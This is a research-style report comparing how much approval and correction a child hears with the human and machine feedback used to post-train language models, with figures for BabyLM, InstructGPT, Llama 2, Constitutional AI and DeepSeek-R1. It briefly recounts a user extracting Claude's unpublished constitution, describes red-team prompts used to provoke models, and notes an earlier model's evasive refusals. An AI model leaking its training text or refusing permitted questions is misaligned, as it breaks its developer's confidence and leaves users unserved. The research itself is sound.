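The corpora in the table are several years old. For a larger corpus, each additional trillion words equals what about 22,000 children from Hart and Risley's professional families, or 77,000 from their families on welfare, would hear in four years. The abstract of Frank's 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, gives the difference between children's and models' language input as at least three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and sometimes as many as six. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics,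 a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

All of this concerns pretraining, since no sentence in the corpus responds to anything the model has written. A developer could make the corpus ten times larger without adding any feedback. A child would look far better instructed than the model if we compared the child's 45 million words with the number of preference labels in post-training, and far worse instructed if we compared the number of times a father says "no" with the trillions of tokens in a corpus.

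Aydin and colleagues think a model absorbs values along with the text, so they would still treat the size of the corpus as somewhat relevant to an argument about upbringing. If they are right, a model gets most of its values from text not addressed to it, as a Tseltal infant learns words from overheard speech.

Frank offers three possible reasons why children need so much less language than language models. Evolution may have prepared their brains for it. They also see, touch and taste the things people talk about. And much of what they hear comes in conversations in which they take part. To support the third reason, he suggests that ChatGPT's success in conversation probably owes much to RLHF, which he calls "interaction training". If interaction explains children's efficiency, adding some should help a model trained on as many words as a child hears.

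### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on the first round, explains the 100-million-word limit by saying that children can acquire language from fewer words.

The limit is generous for a comparison with young children. It is more than twice the four-year total for Hart and Risley's professional families and nearly eight times the total for their families on welfare. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the fourth round, which also allow a model to be trained on its text about ten times. The organisers accept that a child may learn from remembering what she heard, but consider hundreds of repetitions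 implausible. Only 28.4 million of the 100 million words in the official corpus come from recorded conversations with children. The rest includes film subtitles, children's books and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes an item if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in the 2025 round did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of people on GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly.

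The workshop for the 2026 round takes place in late October. In September, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, reported that the best English BLiMP score so far in the new multilingual track was 80.75%. A 360-million-parameter model in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained on only 10 million words, scored 69.6% on BLiMP. The same model scored 50.4% on a test of everyday knowledge, no better than guessing. It had learned a good deal of grammar from a child-sized corpus but almost nothing about how objects behave, which a child can learn by handling them.

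Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of language could produce at best incoherent autocomplete, without the ability to learn a new task from examples in a prompt. The grammar scores are better than that description suggests, but he still seems to be right about learning from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace some of their tests with prompts and concluded that the models had seen too little text for it to work. They cite research in which the mechanisms needed for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Wilcox and colleagues, who helped organise the first round, concluded in a 2025 review that human-scale data is enough for robust generalisations about language, though the models do not yet reach them in a way that resembles a child's.

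The 2025 round also tested interaction directly, with a new track in which a small "student" model could learn from the responses of a larger "teacher". In the organisers' example, the student read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher then revised the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance, much as a parent might repeat a toddler's sentence correctly. The student trained first on the revised text, and then on comparisons in which the teacher's version was marked as better than its own.

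This helped very little. The student averaged 54.1 on the language tasks, against 55.4 for a model of the same design trained only on text. It did better on measures of how closely a model's behaviour resembles a person's, scoring 20.4 against 17.1. The winning entry, whose teacher scored the student's stories, reached 54.4 on the language tasks, while the best text-only model reached 63.0. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that this kind of feedback was not yet as effective as more pretraining on ordinary text. Choshen and colleagues have since dropped the separate track, partly because too few people entered and no entry beat the best text-only submissions.

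A shortage of feedback is unlikely to limit these models for long. The 2026 rules allow the outside model to give up to 100 million rewards, while the highest estimate for a child was 1.3 million feedback events in four years.

### Parents' replies as feedback on grammar

Hart and Risley's counts give a rough idea of how much parental talk is approval or disapproval. Parents in the professional families produced 487 utterances an hour and gave 37 affirmations and prohibitions. If each of those took one utterance, they made up about 7.6% of what parents said. The share was 6.3% in the working-class families and 9.1% in the families on welfare. It stayed below a tenth in all three groups, although the amount of talk varied almost threefold between them.

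Few of those judgements concern grammar. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) cites Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon's 1970 finding that parents rarely correct grammatical errors explicitly. For example, parents seldom tell a child who says "he falled down" that "falled" is wrong.

When a child gets a verb wrong, her father may well reply "yes, he fell down". Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark, in a 2003 paper that Liu and colleagues also cite, call such replies reformulations and treat them as evidence from which a child can learn about her errors. They are hard to count because the father approves of what she said with "yes" and corrects how she said it with "fell", so an observer could record an affirmation, a correction or both. The reply only works as a correction if she notices that he changed the verb and realises that he did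 so because hers was wrong.

Other replies are even less definite. "Okay" suggests that the parent understood, and "what?" suggests that something went wrong, but not whether it was the verb, the pronunciation or background noise. Working out which part of an action earned a response is a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Liu and colleagues cite Gary Marcus (1993), among others, on how hard this problem makes learning from feedback.

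Noise adds to the difficulty, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose a mother says "what?" to 20% of her child's ungrammatical sentences and 10% of the grammatical ones. A single "what?" is then weak evidence. To tell which kind a particular sentence is, with a 5% risk of error either way, the child would have to say it about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\,\left(\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}\right)}{0.2 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx 133 \text{ times.}$$

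If the mother queried half of the ungrammatical sentences instead, about 11 repetitions would be enough. No child tests a single sentence this way, but a child who treats "falled", "goed" and "runned" as the same mistake doesn't need to, because a query about any one of them is evidence about all three. The noise is therefore a serious objection to the idea that children learn from feedback sentence by sentence, but a weaker one if they learn rules.

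### Training on caregivers' replies

Parents give several kinds of reply at once, so it is hard to tell from studying children which kind helps, and withholding one kind for years would be unethical. Liu and colleagues used small language models instead. They built on *Modelling Children's Language Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, who had found that learning from clarification requests such as "what?" made a model's output more grammatical.

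Their models first learned to predict what caregivers say, from 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of recorded conversations with children. The children's own lines were left out of this stage. The researchers then went back to the conversations and used automatic tools to score each caregiver's reply in several ways:

- **Structural alignment** is high when the reply reuses the child's grammatical pattern. "You want milk" matches "I want juice" because both run pronoun, verb, noun.
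- **Communicative feedback** covers acknowledgements such as "okay", which count in favour of what the child said, and clarification requests, which count against it.
- **Semantic contingency** is high when the reply is close in meaning to the child's utterance.
- **Affective feedback** is high when the reply is warm or approving, as in "that's amazing!"

For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model that took a child's utterance and predicted the score of the reply. They then used RLHF to train a small language model, with parents' replies in place of paid raters' judgments. The reward model scored the language model's own utterances as though a parent had replied to them.

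A separate classifier labeled the resulting utterances as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, from the same model before reinforcement learning. The estimates adjust for utterance length and made-up words.

| Reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
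| Acknowledgements | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Models that had read only 100,000 words gave erratic results, with many non-words, so Liu and colleagues left them out of these estimates. Some prior exposure to language seems necessary before the rewards have a consistent effect. But every significant effect was smaller after 10 million words than after 1 million, so a learner who has already heard plenty of language may gain less from these signals.

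Structural alignment probably works because competent speakers are more likely to reuse a child's phrasing when it is well formed. A reward for being echoed is therefore an indirect reward for good grammar, even if the parent isn't trying to teach.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that semantic contingency did harm because of reformulations. If a child says "he falled down" and a parent replies "Yes, he fell down", the two sentences mean almost the same thing, so the error earns a high score. Semantic contingency did lead the models to use more content words, and affective feedback led to longer utterances, so both may help children with something other than grammar.

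Most of the feedback events Hart and Risley counted in professional families were affirmations, and broadly similar affective feedback made the models' grammar slightly worse. A child could hear 32 encouraging remarks an hour and learn nothing about verbs from them. The total number of feedback events therefore overstates the feedback on any one thing the child is learning, as it did with harm to others.

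Liu and colleagues used two tests with sentence pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, the second of which has vocabulary suited to children. None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the scores. An idealised reward that targets grammatical errors directly did raise them, so reinforcement learning can improve performance on these tests. But that reward was trained on the tests' own sentence pairs, so its result is an upper limit, reached with feedback no parent could provide.

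The models may therefore have changed what they say without learning new rules. The outputs of the model trained on structural alignment include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "we are a good boy". A model that comes to rely on a few safe patterns will make fewer mistakes, even if it has learned no more grammar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the tests cover classic questions of grammar that overlap only partly with the mistakes children make. They think it is too early to conclude that the rewards taught no general rules.

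The experiment was also easier than a child's task in some ways. Each reward model learned from the replies of many families, while a child has only her own family's. This averaged out much of the noise in individual replies before the language model received a score. The language model also got a score for every utterance. With up to 6,000 training steps and 1,024 utterances in each, it could receive about 6.1 million scores. The children in Hart and Risley's study produced between 168 and 310 utterances an hour just before they turned three. A child who talked that much from her first birthday would produce 3.5 to 6.4 million utterances in four years. The model may have had a score for about as many utterances as a talkative child produces in early childhood, but its grammar improved by eight percentage points at most.

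## How many human demonstrations and comparisons go into post-training?

Meta's annotators compared pairs of answers 1,418,091 times for Llama 2, a family of chat models released in July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had published much smaller totals the year before. Since then, many developers have either kept their totals private or had other models do the comparing, so the best figures on human feedback are now three to four years old.

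### What developers have published

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers for the model to imitate, which yielded 12,725 training examples. That count somewhat overstates how much they wrote, because the researchers sometimes built several examples from one instruction. Most answers were brief, averaging 38 tokens, or a sentence or two, when contractors had also written the prompt. The contractors also ranked answers to 33,207 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Customers trying out earlier versions of the model had supplied 80% of those prompts.

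*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar project at Anthropic that had no demonstration stage. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose between two possible replies at each of the model's turns. They made about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Early in the project, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

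The fullest figures are in *Llama 2* (2023). Meta set aside millions of ready-made demonstrations from outside sources and collected 27,540 better ones from its own annotators. The researchers checked 180 examples by hand, found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and concluded that people's time might be better spent on comparisons. Meta collected these in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it added annotators and they worked faster. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

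Meta published less about the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) breaks the human comparisons down by topic (82% general English, 7% coding, 6% reasoning and tools, 5% other languages) but doesn't give the total. It also shows that human-written demonstrations had become a small part of the mix. For many prompts, the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model picked the best one to use as the demonstration.

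Some developers do publish everything. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, released the data, code and instructions for a set of models built on Llama 3.1. They took demonstrations partly from public datasets and partly from models, and made comparisons by setting their own model's answers against those of other models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which reused the Tülu 3 method for another open model, describes the method's core as a scaled-up version of UltraFeedback, an earlier procedure for generating synthetic preferences. So the method needs few new human comparisons, if any.

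*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later open model that is also trained with demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments follow the same recipe, the recipe uses 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 comparisons. InstructGPT had about 1/165 as many demonstrations, but people probably wrote only a small part of the 2.1 million. Some of the comparison data comes from sets called "Self-Talk" and "Synthetic Context". According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent sets of human comparisons that Lambert names are HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, from NVIDIA's Nemotron team.

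| Model | Date of report | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Who compared the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | March 2022 | 12,725 | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | People |
| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | April 2022 | No such stage | 162,000 | People |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | People |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Mostly written by models | No total given | People |
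| Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | November 2024 | Public and synthetic, mixed | Synthetic | Models |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | 2.1 million | 150,000 | Probably models |

The companies behind the leading assistants disclose much less. Lambert and colleagues found that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, had public post-training data. Two years later, outsiders still don't know what share of the comparisons behind the newest models comes from people, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 and says that developers probably spend millions on data that never reaches a final model. Companies with popular products can also collect comparisons from their users. OpenAI has shown some ChatGPT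 users two answers and asked which they prefer, but it has not disclosed how many of those choices go into training.

At the pace of their final week, Meta's annotators for Llama 2 would have made 13 million comparisons in a year. A closed laboratory that kept up such an effort could have ten times Llama 2's total, while one that had replaced most of its raters with models could have a tenth of it.

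### One dataset, several totals

InstructGPT's figure of 33,207 counts prompts, while the totals for Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2 count comparisons between two answers. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so InstructGPT's total in pairs depends on how many answers the contractors ranked for each prompt.

| Unit | If every prompt had 4 answers | If every prompt had 9 answers |
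|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 33,207 | 33,207 |
| Answers judged | 133,000 | 299,000 |
| Pairs | 199,000 | 1,195,000 |
| Yes-or-no answers' worth of information | 152,000 | 613,000 |

Ouyang and colleagues don't report the average number of answers per prompt, but they say the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude. Five answers to every prompt would give exactly ten times as many pairs as prompts, or 332,000. InstructGPT would have a seventh as many pairs as Llama 2 at the bottom of the range and almost as many at the top.

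The researchers' training problems show why the pairs shouldn't all count as separate judgements. When they first shuffled every pair into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the particular answers it had seen instead of what made an answer good. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model sees it eight times in one pass. The overfitting stopped when the researchers treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

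Conversations cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a crowdworker asks for the goldfish poem, chooses one of two versions, asks for something shorter, and chooses again. After four such exchanges, one conversation has produced four comparisons. Bai and colleagues say that about four is typical, so their 162,000 comparisons come from roughly 40,000 conversations, which is close to InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings. The two datasets are therefore about the same size if we count how often someone sat down to judge the model on a new topic, even though Anthropic's headline figure is five times as large.

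Meta's conversations for Llama 2 averaged 3.9 turns. If its annotators made a comparison at every turn, as they later did for Llama 3, the 1.4 million comparisons came from about 364,000 conversations.

Developers also differ on which judgements to keep. Annotators for Llama 2 rated how much better the chosen answer was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The share of ratings at the bottom of the scale rose sharply as the model improved, since it is hard to choose between two good answers. These labels were close to noise, since Meta's reward models could predict people's choices in the bottom category only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, and for Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in the top two of four categories. Either rule would reduce Llama 2's total.

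A total can also include judgements that weren't about the model being trained. *Llama 2* lists another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, which would double the count. They include 166,353 from Anthropic's project, where crowdworkers were judging Anthropic's models, and over a million from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use such data, notes that Anthropic had also trained its reward models first on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with the communities' votes as the signal of preference. The people who vote on such sites are judging what other people wrote. A reward model may learn a lot from their votes, just as a child may learn from watching her brother get told off. But neither is feedback on the learner's own act, so none of the 1.5 million comparisons belongs in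 a count of feedback events.

Counting all the annotators' work on Llama 3 gives a larger total than counting only the comparisons from the final round. Meta trained the model in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. The reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far, while the language model trained mainly on the latest batches through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the chosen answers without using a reward model. Comparisons from early rounds still affected the language model indirectly, because the reward model helped to select demonstrations.

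OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts, which the researchers used only to test the reward model. Including these rankings would raise InstructGPT's total by more than half.

The most defensible totals to compare with the feedback a child receives are 33,207 rankings for InstructGPT, 162,000 comparisons for Anthropic's assistant and 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. These include only judgements that people made for each project and that the developer set aside for training. Llama 2's total is slightly too high because it includes the 1,000 examples per batch that Meta held out for testing, but these roughly 14,000 examples are too few to affect the comparison.

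### How many of the labels concern harm?

In the homes Dahl observed, 6.4% of the mothers' interventions were about harm to others. The share of feedback about harm varies more for language models, because it depends on what each developer asked its raters to do.

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons about harm in a separate task. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, for example into helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of its two replies. The other reply counted as the better one. This task produced 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, or 27%. If the project had stopped after the first round of data collection, the share would have been almost half (42,000 of 86,000), because harm made up only 4% of the second round and none of the third.

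Later in 2022, Anthropic showed in *Constitutional AI* that it could do without most of this work. The company trained a model on human labels for helpfulness, then used feedback from AI to make it harmless. It used human labels about harm only to train other models for comparison.

Meta doesn't state how many of the 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 were about safety and how many were about helpfulness. But in one experiment, the researchers held the helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples and varied the safety data from none to the full set of about 100,000. That suggests 10% of the data was about safety, which would be about 142,000 comparisons if the same ratio holds for the whole dataset.

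Meta's annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. They chose a safe answer over an unsafe one in only 18% of the safety comparisons, or between 18,000 and 26,000. Both answers were safe in 47% of the comparisons, and both were unsafe in 35%. These comparisons still concerned safety, since Meta had told the annotators to choose the safest answer. But when both answers are unsafe, a comparison rewards the less bad one. A mother would not tell a son choosing between hitting and biting his sister that biting is the better choice.

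For InstructGPT, the share of feedback about harm is small and hard to interpret. Contractors marked 6.9% of the ranked training prompts as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement, though they didn't check every prompt for every category. If those rates held across all 33,207 prompts, about 2,300 would contain sensitive content and 365 would ask for a moral judgement. Even these figures may exaggerate the feedback about harm, because contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If a user wanted something harmful, the ranking could favour the answer that provided it. OpenAI reversed the priority for its final tests because its researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness.

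Demonstrations about harm are even scarcer. Contractors marked 0.9% of InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations as sensitive, or about 115. Meta gathered only a few thousand safety demonstrations for Llama 2 before switching to comparisons, because the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the annotators' own.

The counts for children and models also come about differently. A mother can correct hitting only when her child hits someone or is about to, so a well-behaved child gets few corrections about harm, and Dahl's figure partly measures how often toddlers hit. A developer can order as many dangerous situations as it is willing to pay for, so a well-behaved model may get just as many labels as a badly behaved one. Anthropic's 44,000 comparisons reflect how long its crowdworkers spent trying to provoke the model, and are little guide to how often it would have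 behaved badly if they hadn't.

### A child and a training run, side by side

The table below sets comparisons against single remarks of approval and correction, and rankings against discipline encounters. The highest four-year estimate for remarks was 1.3 million, in a professional family. The low estimate starts from the 16 remarks an hour that Hart and Risley recorded in families on welfare. If the child sleeps twelve hours a day, has an attentive adult for half of her waking hours, and gets feedback half as often after her third birthday, she receives about 105,000 remarks over the four years.

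The number of encounters ranges from 66,000 to 268,000, of which 2,500 to 17,000 are about harming someone. At two to three attempts each, the encounters about harm amount to 5,000 to 51,000 individual corrections.

| Feedback counted | Child, over four years | Human labels in one run | Larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: encounters against rankings | 66,000–268,000 | InstructGPT: 33,000 | Child, by 2 to 8 times |
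| All: remarks against comparisons | 105,000–1.3 million | Anthropic's assistant: 162,000 | Uncertain, but more likely the child |
| All: remarks against comparisons | 105,000–1.3 million | Llama 2: 1.42 million | Model, by 1.1 to 14 times |
| Harm: encounters against rankings | 2,500–17,000 | InstructGPT: at most about 2,300 | Child, by 1.1 to 7 times |
| Harm: corrections against comparisons | 5,000–51,000 | Anthropic's assistant: 44,000 | Uncertain, but more likely the model |
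| Harm: corrections against comparisons | 5,000–51,000 | Llama 2: 100,000–142,000 | Model, by 2 to 28 times |
| All, including harm | As above | Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: probably few or none | Child |

The safest of these results is that the child receives more feedback than InstructGPT when all feedback is counted. This holds even with every downward adjustment to Dahl's rate, and the count of encounters leaves out praise, which would only increase the child's total. The child's lead could disappear if we counted pairs instead of rankings, since InstructGPT may have had over a million pairs. But then we would also have to count the child's remarks individually, and the two ranges would overlap almost completely.

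Llama 2 received only 9% more comparisons than the highest estimate for all the feedback a child receives. If Dahl's observers missed a fifth of what the mothers did, that estimate rises to about 1.5 million, which is more than Llama 2 received. Dropping the near-ties from Meta's data could also put the child ahead. However, few homes would come near the highest estimate. Llama 2 probably received several times as many human judgements as a child in a more ordinary home, and it received them in 14 weeks.

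Whether a child receives more feedback than Anthropic's assistant depends on the household. A child in a working-class family would hear 395,000 approving and disapproving remarks at Hart and Risley's full rate, more than twice the model's 162,000 comparisons. With the same three reductions as in the low estimate, she would hear about 125,000, fewer than the model's total. Because the difference is so small, we can conclude only that the two totals are of the same order of magnitude.

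The results for harm depend more on what counts as harm than on any observed rate. If only comparisons between a safe answer and an unsafe one count, Llama 2's total falls to between 18,000 and 26,000, in the middle of the child's range. The child's total could also be too low, because Dahl recorded corrections but not approval. A father who says "that's nice" when his daughter strokes the cat gently is not counted, whereas each of the model's comparisons favors the better answer as well as marking down the worse one.

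Meta's safety categories include self-harm and bad medical advice, where the danger is to the person asking. The model itself can't be physically hurt, so none of its labels correspond to telling a child to get down from a couch. Those warnings still count if the question is how often a learner hears that somebody could get hurt. Together, harm to others and the child's own safety made up 44% of Dahl's situations. At his unadjusted rate, that is about 94,000 encounters in four years, or 190,000 to 280,000 single attempts, which is more than Llama 2's safety comparisons. Under a broad reading of Meta's safety data, the model therefore gets more feedback than the child about harm to others, but not about physical danger in general.

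These choices affect the last row least. If Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used few or no new human comparisons, a child receives more human feedback than either model under every estimate, even in a home where adults rarely comment on what she does. If judgements made by models also count, however, Olmo 3's 150,000 comparisons fall within the child's range.

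## Do AI-generated feedback and large reinforcement-learning runs close the gap?

The totals grow quickly when a model also gets feedback from another model or an automatic check. In 2022, a language model at Anthropic made 182,831 comparisons about harm, over four times as many as the company's crowdworkers had made for its earlier assistant. People had given it 16 short principles to judge by and a few worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run in which simple rules scored more than five million attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

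If AI-generated feedback and the rewards from large reinforcement-learning runs all count, a recent model may get as much feedback as a child or more, even if its developer employs few human raters. But rewarding a model for a correct sum teaches it little about how to treat people, and a model that applies 16 principles 182,831 times may only be repeating their content.

### How a model labels comparisons

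The method in *Constitutional AI* has two stages, and the first produces demonstrations. The researchers started with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human comparisons, and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model named an app. They then had it criticise its answer against a principle, then rewrite the answer. The critique was that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the rewrite advised against it. They ran this cycle four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Finally, they trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

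In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate *feedback model* compares them. The feedback model reads the conversation, the two answers (marked A and B) and a principle from another set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probability the feedback model assigns to each letter, which preserves near-ties in the data. This worked much better than recording only the winner.

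It worked less well when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first. By the end of its reasoning it had committed itself to one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers' remedy was to keep every such label between 40% and 60%. In Bradley and Terry's formula, a probability $p$ that A is better corresponds to a difference in scores of

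$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 99% therefore trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. The labels still show which answer is better, but they give little information about how much better it is.

The reward model learned from these machine comparisons about harm and from human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

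| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 for rewriting, 16 for comparing | None |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Rewritten answers, used as demonstrations | None | About 731,000 |
| Comparisons about harm | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons about helpfulness | 135,296 | None |

On average, the feedback model applied each of its principles about 11,400 times.

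Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. It also hardly ever dodged a question, which the human-trained model often did. Part of this advantage comes from a change in the instructions. When crowdworkers labelled the older data, Anthropic had told them to consider only harm, a standard that evasive answers such as "I can't answer that" easily meet. For the new test, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the human-trained model was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned.

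### Machine labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, relabel pairs that people had already compared. Then they trained one small model with the human labels and another with the machine labels, and asked people to judge the results.

Lee and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on machine labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time. For a model trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the machine-label and human-label models was statistically significant. In conversations about harmful subjects, people rated 88% of the machine-label model's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the starting model. The researchers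 estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

The AI labeller agreed with human raters only 78% of the time, even on summaries where the raters had been confident. Labellers, especially small ones, also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Reward models trained on machine labels were also worse at predicting people's choices in all three tasks. On harm, they got 69.7% right, against 72.1% for reward models trained on human labels. Yet harm is the task where machine labels produced the better language model, possibly because the human labels were poor. They came from the Anthropic project whose crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so a labeller could disagree with them and be right.

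### What developers do now

Anthropic still uses the method, but with a much longer text in place of the short lists. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 gives reasons for the values it sets out, while the old one listed standalone principles. The company thinks explanations help a model handle situations the rules don't cover. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and answers that follow it, and to rank possible responses, all of which can be used to train later versions. The company doesn't say how many rankings Claude produces, so they can't be included in the count.

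*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the constitution before Anthropic had published it. Amanda Askell confirmed at the time that Anthropic had used the text in training. Claude was therefore trained on the rules themselves as well as on judgements based on them. This report counts only the judgements as feedback events and treats training on the rules as instruction.

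Other developers put more work into the judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train a large model as a judge. The judge reads two answers, writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then scores them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) combines automatic checks with judges of this kind for tasks with no single correct answer. One judge checks a research report against a list of requirements and marks each as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The developers found that "partially satisfied" often disagreed with experts' preferences, so they converted the three verdicts into two reward values.

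Some developers finish training their models using only prompts whose answers a program can verify, as *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The Mellum2 developers preferred this to RLHF because a reward model's errors could mask the useful part of the training signal.

Users of a deployed product could supply feedback too, since every thumbs up or down is a response to something the model did. DeepSeek reports that some of the prompts in R1's preference data came from users who had agreed to share them, but another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judged the answers. It judged each pair four times, with the order assigned at random, and DeepSeek averaged the results. Only pairs with a clear difference in score went into the final set of 66,000. Because the users supplied prompts but no judgements, they don't add to the number of feedback events from people.

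### Counting attempts

DeepSeek's report describes R1, the finished product, and R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls R1's recipe the clearest published one for a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It also notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirror this recipe.

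R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps. In each step the model received 32 questions and answered each of them 16 times, which gives

$$10{,}400 \times 32 \times 16 = 5{,}324{,}800 \text{ rollouts.}$$

That is four times the highest estimate of how many approving and correcting remarks a child receives in four years. The run went through its questions 1.6 times, so it used about 208,000 different questions, and the model attempted each about 26 times.

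Every attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format, with the reasoning and the answer inside their own labelled sections. The training method then compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose that all 16 answers have the correct format and four are right. Each right answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so some of the five million rollouts contributed nothing to training.

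Other runs with usable settings are smaller. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters tried 128 mathematics problems per step, eight times each. The researchers studied the version from step 460, after 471,040 attempts, when the share of correct attempts had risen from 7% to 50%. A run in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, had 500 steps with 256 questions each and five attempts per question, or 640,000 attempts. An attempt earned its reward if the answer exactly matched the known one. The total stays at 640,000 under the rule that a judgement counts once, although training went over each batch of attempts four times and so used the feedback 2.56 million times.

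Leading developers probably run far more attempts than these experiments did, but how many more is unclear. NVIDIA's settings for Nemotron 3 Nano give 2,048 attempts per step, so that run would have passed the highest estimate for a child after about 640 steps. The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book estimates that post-training took only about 5% of the computing behind R1, and reports that the computing used for post-training has grown dramatically since. But more computing doesn't necessarily mean more attempts, because the attempts also get longer. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the median attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917.

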